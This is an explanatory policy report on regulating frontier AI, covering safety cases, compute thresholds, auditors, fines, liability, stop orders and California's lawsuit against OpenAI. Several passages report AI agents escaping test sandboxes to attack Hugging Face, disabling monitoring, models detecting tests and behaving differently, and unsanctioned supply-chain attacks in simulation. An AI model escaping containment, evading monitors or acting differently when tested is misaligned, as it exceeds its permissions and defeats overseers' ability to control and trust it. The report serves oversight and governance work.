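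Approving the company may work better than approving each model, because a company's security and testing procedures change more slowly. The FAA does something similar when it approves a factory separately from an aircraft design. Behrens and Özcan explain that British nuclear operators also have to update their safety cases when they make significant changes, and a developer could similarly re-examine whatever a new model affects. AI's fast pace has one advantage for regulators. People may use a popular model more in a month than they fly in a year, so rare failures can show up quickly if someone is looking for them.

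### Products that nobody can recall

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, airlines stopped flying it. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight or stolen AI model in this way, so approval before release and protection against theft become more important. Kierans and colleagues say that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. A similar rule would give AI developers a strong reason to protect their models.

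If a model stays on the developer's computers, a recall can work better than it does for aircraft. The company can stop every copy at once, or replace them all overnight.

### A product that notices the test

Robinson also warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once people are using them, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026). This problem doesn't arise when inspecting a reactor vessel for corrosion, but regulators have faced it with cars. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the difference by measuring emissions during real driving, and the European Union later added road tests.

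If Heron can do something similar, approval based on laboratory tests loses much of its value. Monitoring in real use becomes more important, and a sealed network protects people whether or not Heron detects the test. The AI version is harder to investigate, though. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the cheat into the code, where investigators could find it. Heron's developer might not know that the model behaves differently during tests, and would have no such code to search.

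### Proof, investigation, reports and inspectors

The burden of proof can move to AI almost unchanged, because it determines only what happens when the evidence is unclear. In that case, Heron's release is delayed if the developer has to show that it is safe, but goes ahead if the regulator has to show that it is dangerous. The developer has most of the evidence, but requiring proof that nobody can give amounts to a ban. Robinson says the industry can't yet clearly define alignment, so no company could prove that its model is aligned. It would be fairer to ask for proof of something narrower, such as that Heron's test environment has no route to the internet. *Certified Safe* favours considering an approval system but lists several steps that governments should seriously pursue before they apply one to frontier models.

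Independent investigation may work even better for AI than for aviation. Crash investigators can't repeat a crash, but AI investigators could put the same model in the same situation a thousand times. METR's staff couldn't do this after the attack on Hugging Face, because they didn't have the access they needed to run the research model. A permanent investigation board would need a legal right to run the model as well as to see the records.

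Reporting without blame needs more adaptation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), engineers in dangerous industries believe that organisations can often foresee and avoid catastrophes if they learn from near misses. NASA protects pilots who report near misses by removing their names. But there are only about five frontier AI developers, so readers might recognise the company even in an anonymous report. Protecting those who report from punishment would therefore matter more than keeping them anonymous.

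Resident inspectors suit an industry with few companies, especially if its main problem is culture. Robinson blamed this year's mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. An inspector who works beside staff for a year may find out whether they skip checks before a launch, which a published safety plan won't reveal.

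That inspector also needs an employer who will listen to bad news. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* argues that White House orders in 2025 reduced the NRC's independence by giving the president's budget office oversight of its rulemaking and demanding faster licensing. The three AI bills before Congress would place their regulator inside the Commerce Department, where it would probably start with less independence than the NRC once had.

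### Safety cases

In a safety case, a company argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions, and supports each step with evidence. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and they have since spread to fields including healthcare and high-rise buildings. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

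Suppose Heron's developer wants to run 1,000 research agents inside the company and claims that they won't break into anyone else's computers. It argues that its sandbox will contain them and that monitors would alert staff in time if one got out. As evidence, it provides the results of a month of escape attempts by skilled attackers and a record of how quickly staff caught planted break-ins. A reviewer can challenge each part of this argument, which offers much more to question than a list of test scores would. For example, the reviewer could ask whether the attackers tried the service that supplies the agents with software, which July's agents exploited, and whether an agent that got out could disable the monitors.

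Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering at York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. AI safety cases mostly justify a model after the developer has built it, on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. One published AI template attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. The York researchers want developers to start the safety case before training and revise it until they retire the model.

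The easiest safety case to make is that a model isn't capable of causing a particular harm. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have sketched such an argument about hacking. The argument fails once a model becomes good at hacking, and the developer then has to show that its controls will prevent the harm. This is harder to show because models are also becoming harder to monitor.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people think and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. Experience in older industries gives some support to Greenblatt's worry. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found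 that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A safety case for Heron would need a reviewer who wants to find its flaws and has the power to reject it.

### Rules before the science

Opponents of binding rules often argue that the science of testing AI is too young. Supporters reply that the older regimes also began before their science was mature, and the history mostly supports this. The United States began certifying aircraft designs in 1927, decades before anyone proposed a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. American companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it from 1938, ten years before the British streptomycin trial helped establish the modern randomised trial. American officials were licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, but probabilistic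 risk assessment arrived only in 1975.

Dangerous products have reached the public because the science was immature. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke apart in the air in 1954 because of metal fatigue. The manufacturer had tested a section of fuselage through about 16,000 simulated flights, but the two aircraft failed after only about 1,290 and 900. The test was misleading because the manufacturer had earlier put the same section under unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal. Investigators worked out what had happened, and later airliners were safer.

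Early regulators made up for some of their ignorance by keeping reactors away from cities and requiring wide safety margins. AI regulators could similarly require sealed test environments and small initial releases without waiting for better science. But the older industries also learned from their mistakes. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safety of today's reactors partly to "extensive trial and error". That people who know how to run nuclear plants learned partly this way is awkward for Robinson, who thinks the time for trial and error in AI is over.

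How much AI developers can learn from older industries depends on how large an AI failure could be. After the Comet crashes, engineers could fix the next aircraft. If an AI failure could be too large to allow a second attempt, the history of these industries offers little guidance on getting it right the first time. That history is a reasonable guide for smaller failures, including this year's escapes from test environments.

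Copying the nuclear industry could also be expensive. The investment firm a16z points out that American reactors became much more expensive and took much longer to build in the 1980s, after accidents alarmed the public and regulators stepped in. It gives the example of a Washington utility that started five reactors and finished one, but poor standardisation was a major cause of that failure. Accidents also do harm beyond their immediate damage. The Tony Blair Institute estimates that energy-related carbon dioxide emissions could have been 6% lower in 2023 if the world hadn't turned away from nuclear power after Chernobyl. That supports Teo's view that an industry needs public trust to grow.

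### Evidence that a borrowed tool works

A regulator can reasonably try a tool because it worked in another field, but it should soon have evidence from AI itself. To test safety cases, it could plant known flaws in some and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also compare the hazards that developers listed with the incidents that followed. If most incidents came from hazards that no developer had listed, or if no safety case ever led a company to change its plans, the safety cases would probably be doing little to improve safety.

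A rise in incident reports in the first year would be encouraging, because it would suggest that people trusted the system enough to use it. After that, common mistakes such as misconfigured sandboxes should become rare if companies are learning from one another's reports.

Inspectors are harder to evaluate because there are so few developers. Suppose a government placed inspectors in three companies six months before the others, and each company would normally have two serious incidents in that time. If the inspectors had no effect, the three companies would average six incidents in total. A drop to three would look impressive, but there would be about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer through luck alone.

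Near misses are more common, so they would give a clearer answer, but good inspectors would also uncover ones that companies had overlooked, so the count might rise even as safety improved. It would be better to compare events that software records automatically at every company, such as blocked attempts to leave a sandbox, and to check that the companies count them the same way.

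## Deciding which models are covered and who checks them

Hugging Face hosts more than two million AI models, and almost none of them could help anyone cause a disaster. A law on frontier models therefore needs a trigger, a test that determines which models and companies it covers. If the trigger is too broad, inspectors will waste time on harmless models, but if it is too narrow, they may miss a dangerous one.

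### Four triggers

| Trigger | Where governments use it | Main advantage | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California, New York and Illinois, and more than 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU | A developer can calculate it before training starts | Small models that learned from large ones |
| Revenue | More than $500 million a year for the heaviest duties in the three states | Easy to check, and spares small firms | Well-funded companies with little to sell yet |
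| Measured capability | The National Security Agency's voluntary hacking review | Closest to the danger itself | Abilities that testers fail to draw out |
| Designation by a regulator | The European Commission | Can reach a model that no number catches | Models that officials don't know about |

The three states count the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Their thresholds are so similar that a developer covered in one state will almost certainly be covered in the others if it operates there, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but a model that exceeds it is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can argue that it does not.

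Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. If Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, has a trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>

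which is just over the states' threshold. The developer knows both numbers in advance. That matters in California, where the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), tells the department to consider whether a definition is simple, whether companies can apply it before training, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

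A fixed compute threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of those 200 will be far behind the best models of their time.

The revenue test keeps the heaviest duties off small firms, but it also exempts companies that build powerful models before they have much revenue. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above the threshold, the three states would require basic transparency reports and incident reports from it, but no safety framework, and Illinois would not require an audit. California's bill originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million,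 and legislators raised it to $500 million in response to opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York first defined a large developer partly by its spending on computing, which could have covered such a company. It later switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### A dangerous model below the threshold

Suppose Heron's developer now trains Heron Mini, a model with 100 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens, a trillion of which Heron generated. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs and can acquire similar abilities with much less computation. The training takes 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and generating Heron's share of the data takes roughly another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Even if regulators count both, the total is only 8% of the states' threshold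 and is also below the EU's.

If Heron Mini gives novices nearly as much help with biological weapons as Heron does, it is nearly as dangerous. Yet the company could release it without publishing the transparency report that the three states require for a frontier model.

New York's original RAISE bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. At $2 an hour for each chip, training Heron Mini would cost about $8 million, so the bill would have covered it. The final definition in the New York State Senate text has no such clause. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill's duties as falling on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, so even the original would not have covered a start-up that bought Heron's outputs and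 made the same small model.

A model can also become more dangerous after training if its users give it more computation. Suppose a model below the threshold breaks into a certain kind of network on 20% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and a user lets it try 20 times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup> ≈ 99%

The state thresholds don't account for this because they count only the computation used to train or modify a model. Including the computation used to run it would be difficult, since customers decide how long to run a model and the developer can't know that in advance. California's legislators recognised that their threshold might not be enough, and wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

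A capability trigger could cover both kinds of model, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would also have a reason to test badly. Designation is more flexible. The European Commission can designate a model below its computation threshold after considering factors such as the model's size, abilities and number of users, so it could add Heron Mini. But designation takes time, invites lobbying, and leaves companies unsure whether the rules will apply to them. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology.

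Computation still seems the best first screen, if the rules cover a whole company once one of its models crosses the threshold. Heron's developer would then have to run short capability tests on every model it releases, including Heron Mini. Regulators could reserve designation for models from companies that have never crossed the threshold.

### Testers, auditors and resident examiners

The main candidates for checking a covered model are government staff who test models, private auditors whom the developer hires, and government examiners who work inside the company.

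| | Government testers | Auditors hired by the developer | Examiners inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Depends on the company's goodwill unless a law guarantees more | Records and staff relevant to the audit, under the company's security rules | Potentially daily access to staff, records and models |
| Expertise | Can use secret knowledge about weapons, but government pay is lower | Can pay market salaries, but few firms know both auditing and AI safety | Learn how one company really works, but may miss what others do better |
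| Independence | Independent of the company, but perhaps not of politicians | Weak if the company can replace them | The company doesn't pay them, but they may grow close to its staff |
| Speed | Days or weeks before a release | Usually once a year | Can raise a problem the same day |

These people would find different problems at different times. A government tester could discover that Heron helps novices make weapons but might never learn that its developer skipped a security check. An auditor could find the missing check in the records, perhaps a year later. By then, the company may have retired that model if it releases a new Heron every six months. An examiner inside the company could object before the launch, which makes this the best arrangement for internal deployment, but none of the three state laws provides for such an examiner.

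Auditors may also be hard to find. Illinois requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with employees or contractors who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expect this to reduce the number of eligible auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law demands. Cybersecurity auditors could perhaps learn about AI safety before the first audits in 2028.

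### Staff, money and powers

The United States has the weakest of the three main public bodies. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). No statute lets CAISI demand access to a model. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

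CAISI received $10 million of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to U.S. House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP says a government loan brought CAISI's budget to about $15 million in the 2026 financial year. That would pay for about 43 technical employees, at IFP's estimated full cost of about $350,000 a year each, and leave nothing for computing. The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, which IFP thinks would cover only basic evaluations and standards. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, says it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

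Its independence is also in doubt. In June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). None of this shows that anyone changed a test result, but outsiders can't check results that the centre doesn't publish.

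Britain's AI Security Institute has about £80 million a year, roughly seven times CAISI's 2026 budget. It had more than 30 technical researchers when it issued its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It is part of a government department, so it isn't fully independent of ministers either, but it publishes unwelcome findings about named models. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute's main weakness is still that it has no legal right to examine models, a gap the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee criticised.

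The EU AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models for the European Commission, has the strongest powers. The Commission can evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code and appoint independent experts to help. The office started with about €46.5 million and had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, innovation and other parts of the Act. It may therefore have to rely on outside experts for difficult tests, and it could again be hard to find people with no ties to the developers.

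New York and Illinois fund supervision by dividing the cost of administering their laws among the large developers, so the funding doesn't depend on a yearly budget. Although the developers pay, they can't switch to a more lenient state office, as they could if they were hiring a private auditor.

### When the company pays the auditor

Some of the clearest evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. When the researchers had independent engineers measure again, 59% exceeded it.

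For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment tested the reforms together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

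Financial auditing has tried other remedies. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million a year from auditing it and $27 million from other work. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. It gave independent directors, rather than managers, the job of hiring the auditor, and made the partner in charge of an audit step down after five years. It also created a board to inspect auditors. The board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, as did 39% in 2024. Inspectors focus on riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but the reforms had still not solved the problem two decades later.

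Illinois has adopted only part of this. Its rules cover financial ties and fees, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. With only about five frontier developers, an auditor that loses one client may lose a fifth of its potential market. The draft federal Great American AI Act would have the government license and oversee auditors, according to DLA Piper (2026), but developers would still hire them.

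The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closer to the Gujarat model. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and fund the system through industry fees. The paper recommends this over direct federal testing partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence. But the fees would be optional, so a company with something to hide could stay out unless another law required it to take part.

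The clearinghouse would also need a way to check the auditors' work. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney again. A second auditor could likewise repeat a test on the same version of Heron, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether its developer had "substantially complied" with a vague safety plan.

### What an auditor needs to see

To check whether a company followed its plan, an auditor needs internal records, private interviews with staff and the freedom to choose what to inspect. Suppose Heron's developer skipped a required check on 10 of its 200 internal deployments. An auditor who inspects 20 deployments at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one failure, and inspecting 50 raises that to about 95%. But if the company chooses the sample, the auditor may find no failures even in a much larger one.

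The auditor must also be able to run the model, with and without its safeguards, and read its reasoning to judge whether the model is dangerous. The auditor needs permission to plant harmful actions and see whether anyone notices them in order to assess the monitoring.

Illinois gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for an audit of compliance. That may not include running the model, and the company can forbid copying. An auditor may need software to search thousands of agent transcripts, so if the auditor can't copy them, the company would have to provide trustworthy tools for reading them on its own premises.

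There are no audits under the Illinois law yet, so the closest examples are METR's two reviews from 2026. At OpenAI, METR saw enough records to establish much of what the agents did, but it could not run the research model, so it could not learn how the agents would behave in other circumstances. At Anthropic, METR saw enough to form an opinion on how much AI was speeding up research, but the company's redactions keep readers from checking much of METR's reasoning.

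## Making developers comply

If an auditor finds that the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, skipped ten safety checks, the auditor can only report it. Someone else has to make the company run the checks. A company that considers only money will obey a rule if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that a regulator notices the violation, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If skipping three months of safety work would gain Heron's developer $500 million, and the regulator had a one in four chance of noticing, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion.

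### Publicity

Bad publicity is the mildest form of pressure and doesn't require a court. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that later complained about OpenAI's missing risk tiers, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model was both good at hacking and able to work alone for long periods.

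Few customers could judge who was right, and a company can argue over what a vague promise meant. Publicity seems to work better after something has visibly gone wrong. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its test environments and asked California for a stricter law. But public accusations can be inaccurate. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, when its agents had escaped from a test.

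### Eight minutes of revenue

From January 2027, New York will be able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for a later one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. That quarter had 92 days, or 132,480 minutes, so the company took in

$17 billion ÷ 132,480 ≈ $128,000 a minute

and would have earned the maximum first fine in about eight minutes. California's maximum under SB 53 is also $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to the National Law Review. Heron's developer would have to commit 500 violations, and pay the maximum for each, before the fines cancelled out its $500 million gain.

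A daily fine is harder to ignore. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill from June, would impose fines of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Even so, a company with Anthropic's revenue could pay the maximum every day for a year with about half a percent of that revenue.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a company with steady revenue, 3% is about 11 days' worth. For a fast-growing AI company it is less, because the law uses turnover from the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had matched it, the maximum fine in 2026 would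 be $168 million, less than a day's revenue at the 2026 rate. That is still far more than an American state can fine a developer for one violation, and companies with little revenue can still be fined up to €15 million.

### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined anyone under its frontier AI rules. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

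Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and most of July's agents were copies of an unreleased model. A few were copies of a model already on sale, so the Commission may have an argument for acting. However, its unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

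### Paying the people harmed

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, so legislators don't have to guess the right fine in advance. Suppose Heron's agents knock a payment company offline and 10,000 shops each lose $2,000 in sales. Full compensation would be $20 million, or 20 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation.

But the shops might get nothing. SB 53 gives victims no right to sue over a violation, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators traded away liability provisions. The shops would have to sue under ordinary negligence law and show that the developer's carelessness caused their loss. Even then, courts often refuse to compensate people who lost only money. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income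 through a negligence claim unless they had also suffered injury or property damage.

Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove carelessness. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including strict liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, but a ruling on whether strict liability applies to a chatbot would matter to every developer. As described earlier, liability is limited in the worst disasters because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

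### Making it personal

Executives may care more about losing their careers than about their company losing eight minutes of revenue. The Florida Attorney General wants a court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for what the complaint calls "reckless and willful conduct".

Other industries have held executives personally responsible. Since 2002, the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison. In Britain, regulators fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 in 2023 over a botched computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. In 2022, an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach.

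Personal liability works poorly if no single person both knew about the danger and had the authority to act, as may have happened at OpenAI before July's attack. A law that punished only knowing violations could even encourage executives not to ask about dangers. Requiring a named executive to certify before each major test that the containment works would solve much of this problem, though the company might still pay the executive's fine unless the law forbade it.

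### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on 30 September. On 16 November he sued OpenAI and its controlling foundation in San Francisco Superior Court, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". The state says OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous, yet removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times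 during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

Both of the state's legal claims rest on general laws that long predate AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares. The state can therefore make these claims even though officials had already said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

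The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove, because the court can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld such a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer. OpenAI could argue that the July attack harmed one company rather than the public. The state answers that everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer now bears the risk of the next attack.

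The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, but the total could depend far more on how the court counts violations than on that rate. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could instead count misleading statements, or the people who received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

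The state has also asked the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An order could matter more than the money, because the company would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed. But it would be difficult to word, since a requirement to test "safely" would be hard to enforce and a specific network design might soon be out of date.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The same problem at other labs may help OpenAI argue that it took ordinary care, but it wouldn't excuse a misleading statement about its own tests. The case is at an early stage, and the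 state has not yet had to prove its allegations at trial.

California and OpenAI also disagree about how open the company has been. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has cooperated and will continue to. Bonta also uses the company's publications against it, including its October disclosure that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. If candid reports mainly supply evidence for lawsuits, companies will write fewer of them. A protected channel for reporting near misses, like the one Microsoft proposes, would reduce this problem.

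### Why detection depends on employees

The attack on Hugging Face came to light partly because it had a victim. A skipped test or a deleted warning usually has no victim, so the regulator may never learn of it unless someone inside the company reports it.

Suppose 20 employees know that Heron's developer hid a bad result, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

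1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

If only three of them would take the risk, it falls to 14%. This matters because SB 53's new protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. Those staff can sue over retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on what the company is doing about a report. The channel is less useful if the people who read the reports also hid the problem.

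Employees who report a developer's violations can lose money even when the reporting is legal. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the term after journalists revealed it. America's financial regulator offsets such losses by paying informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and one informant received $279 million. Under the same scheme, someone who reported a first violation of New York's law would receive nothing, because the maximum fine does not exceed $1 million.

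The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool that lets developers' staff report directly to the regulator. The office needs people who can understand a technical complaint quickly, particularly if the model is still running.

### Ordering a model to stop

The most severe measure is the power to order a developer to stop, since a developer can pay a fine and carry on. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would give this power to the Commerce Secretary, and California's AB 1 would give it to a state agency. The European Commission already has this power within the EU, but it generally has to evaluate the model first and find a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That could take too long in an emergency.

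The longer an order to stop lasts, the stronger the evidence for it should be. In the earlier made-up example, each day of delay cost Heron's developer about $5.6 million, and the feared disaster would cost $100 billion. A two-week stop would cost $78 million, so it would be worthwhile if it removed a 1 in 1,300 chance of the disaster. A year-long stop would cost about $2 billion and would need to remove a 1 in 50 chance. Customers' losses would raise both figures, but the comparison still supports letting an official order a short stop on a credible warning, such as an employee's report with logs attached, and requiring much better evidence to renew it.

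The developer would probably ask a federal judge to suspend the order during the case. The judge would consider whether the developer was likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and how a suspension would affect the public. Judges would probably accept well-supported technical findings, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Congress would therefore be wise to define "danger" itself.

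Aviation law offers a useful timetable for appeals. When the FAA revokes a certificate in an emergency, the holder has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days. The order normally stays in force in the meantime. An AI company could tolerate a similar process more easily than years of litigation, but the reviewers would need their own experts and permission to see classified evidence.

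An order can still fail if it covers the wrong use. If the Secretary banned Heron's sale but not its internal deployment, the agents doing research inside the company would keep running.

### Models and companies out of reach

Stop orders hardly work on open-weight models. Suppose people have downloaded Heron Mini 1,000 times before officials discover that it helps novices make weapons. If the authorities delete 99% of the copies, ten remain, and their owners can make as many more as they like. Fining the developer would punish it without undoing the release.

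Regulators therefore have to impose requirements before a developer publishes a model's parameters. They could require tests on versions that outsiders have retrained to remove the refusals, or have a few researchers use the model before anyone can download it. American developers might object that publishing parameters is a form of speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the Constitution protects computer source code, though the argument is weaker for parameters, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

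Rules are also harder to enforce against foreign developers. The EU makes companies from outside the bloc appoint a representative there, which gives the regulator someone to contact, but its main leverage is the power to cut off access to European customers. A Chinese company that gives its model away and has no European business has little to lose from a fine or a ban. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects such models to be adopted faster because they are cheap and easy to access, and they could then become widely embedded in Britain's economy.

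Governments can still regulate the organisations that use or host the models. Britain could forbid its banks and power companies from running an unapproved model, and require cloud companies to stop serving it. This would protect important services from a model that behaves badly, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from running one at home.

### Washington against the states

A state can fine developers and issue stop orders only as long as federal law allows it. Congress can override state law, and a company accused of breaking SB 53 could then ask a judge to dismiss the case. The president can't repeal a state law by himself, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

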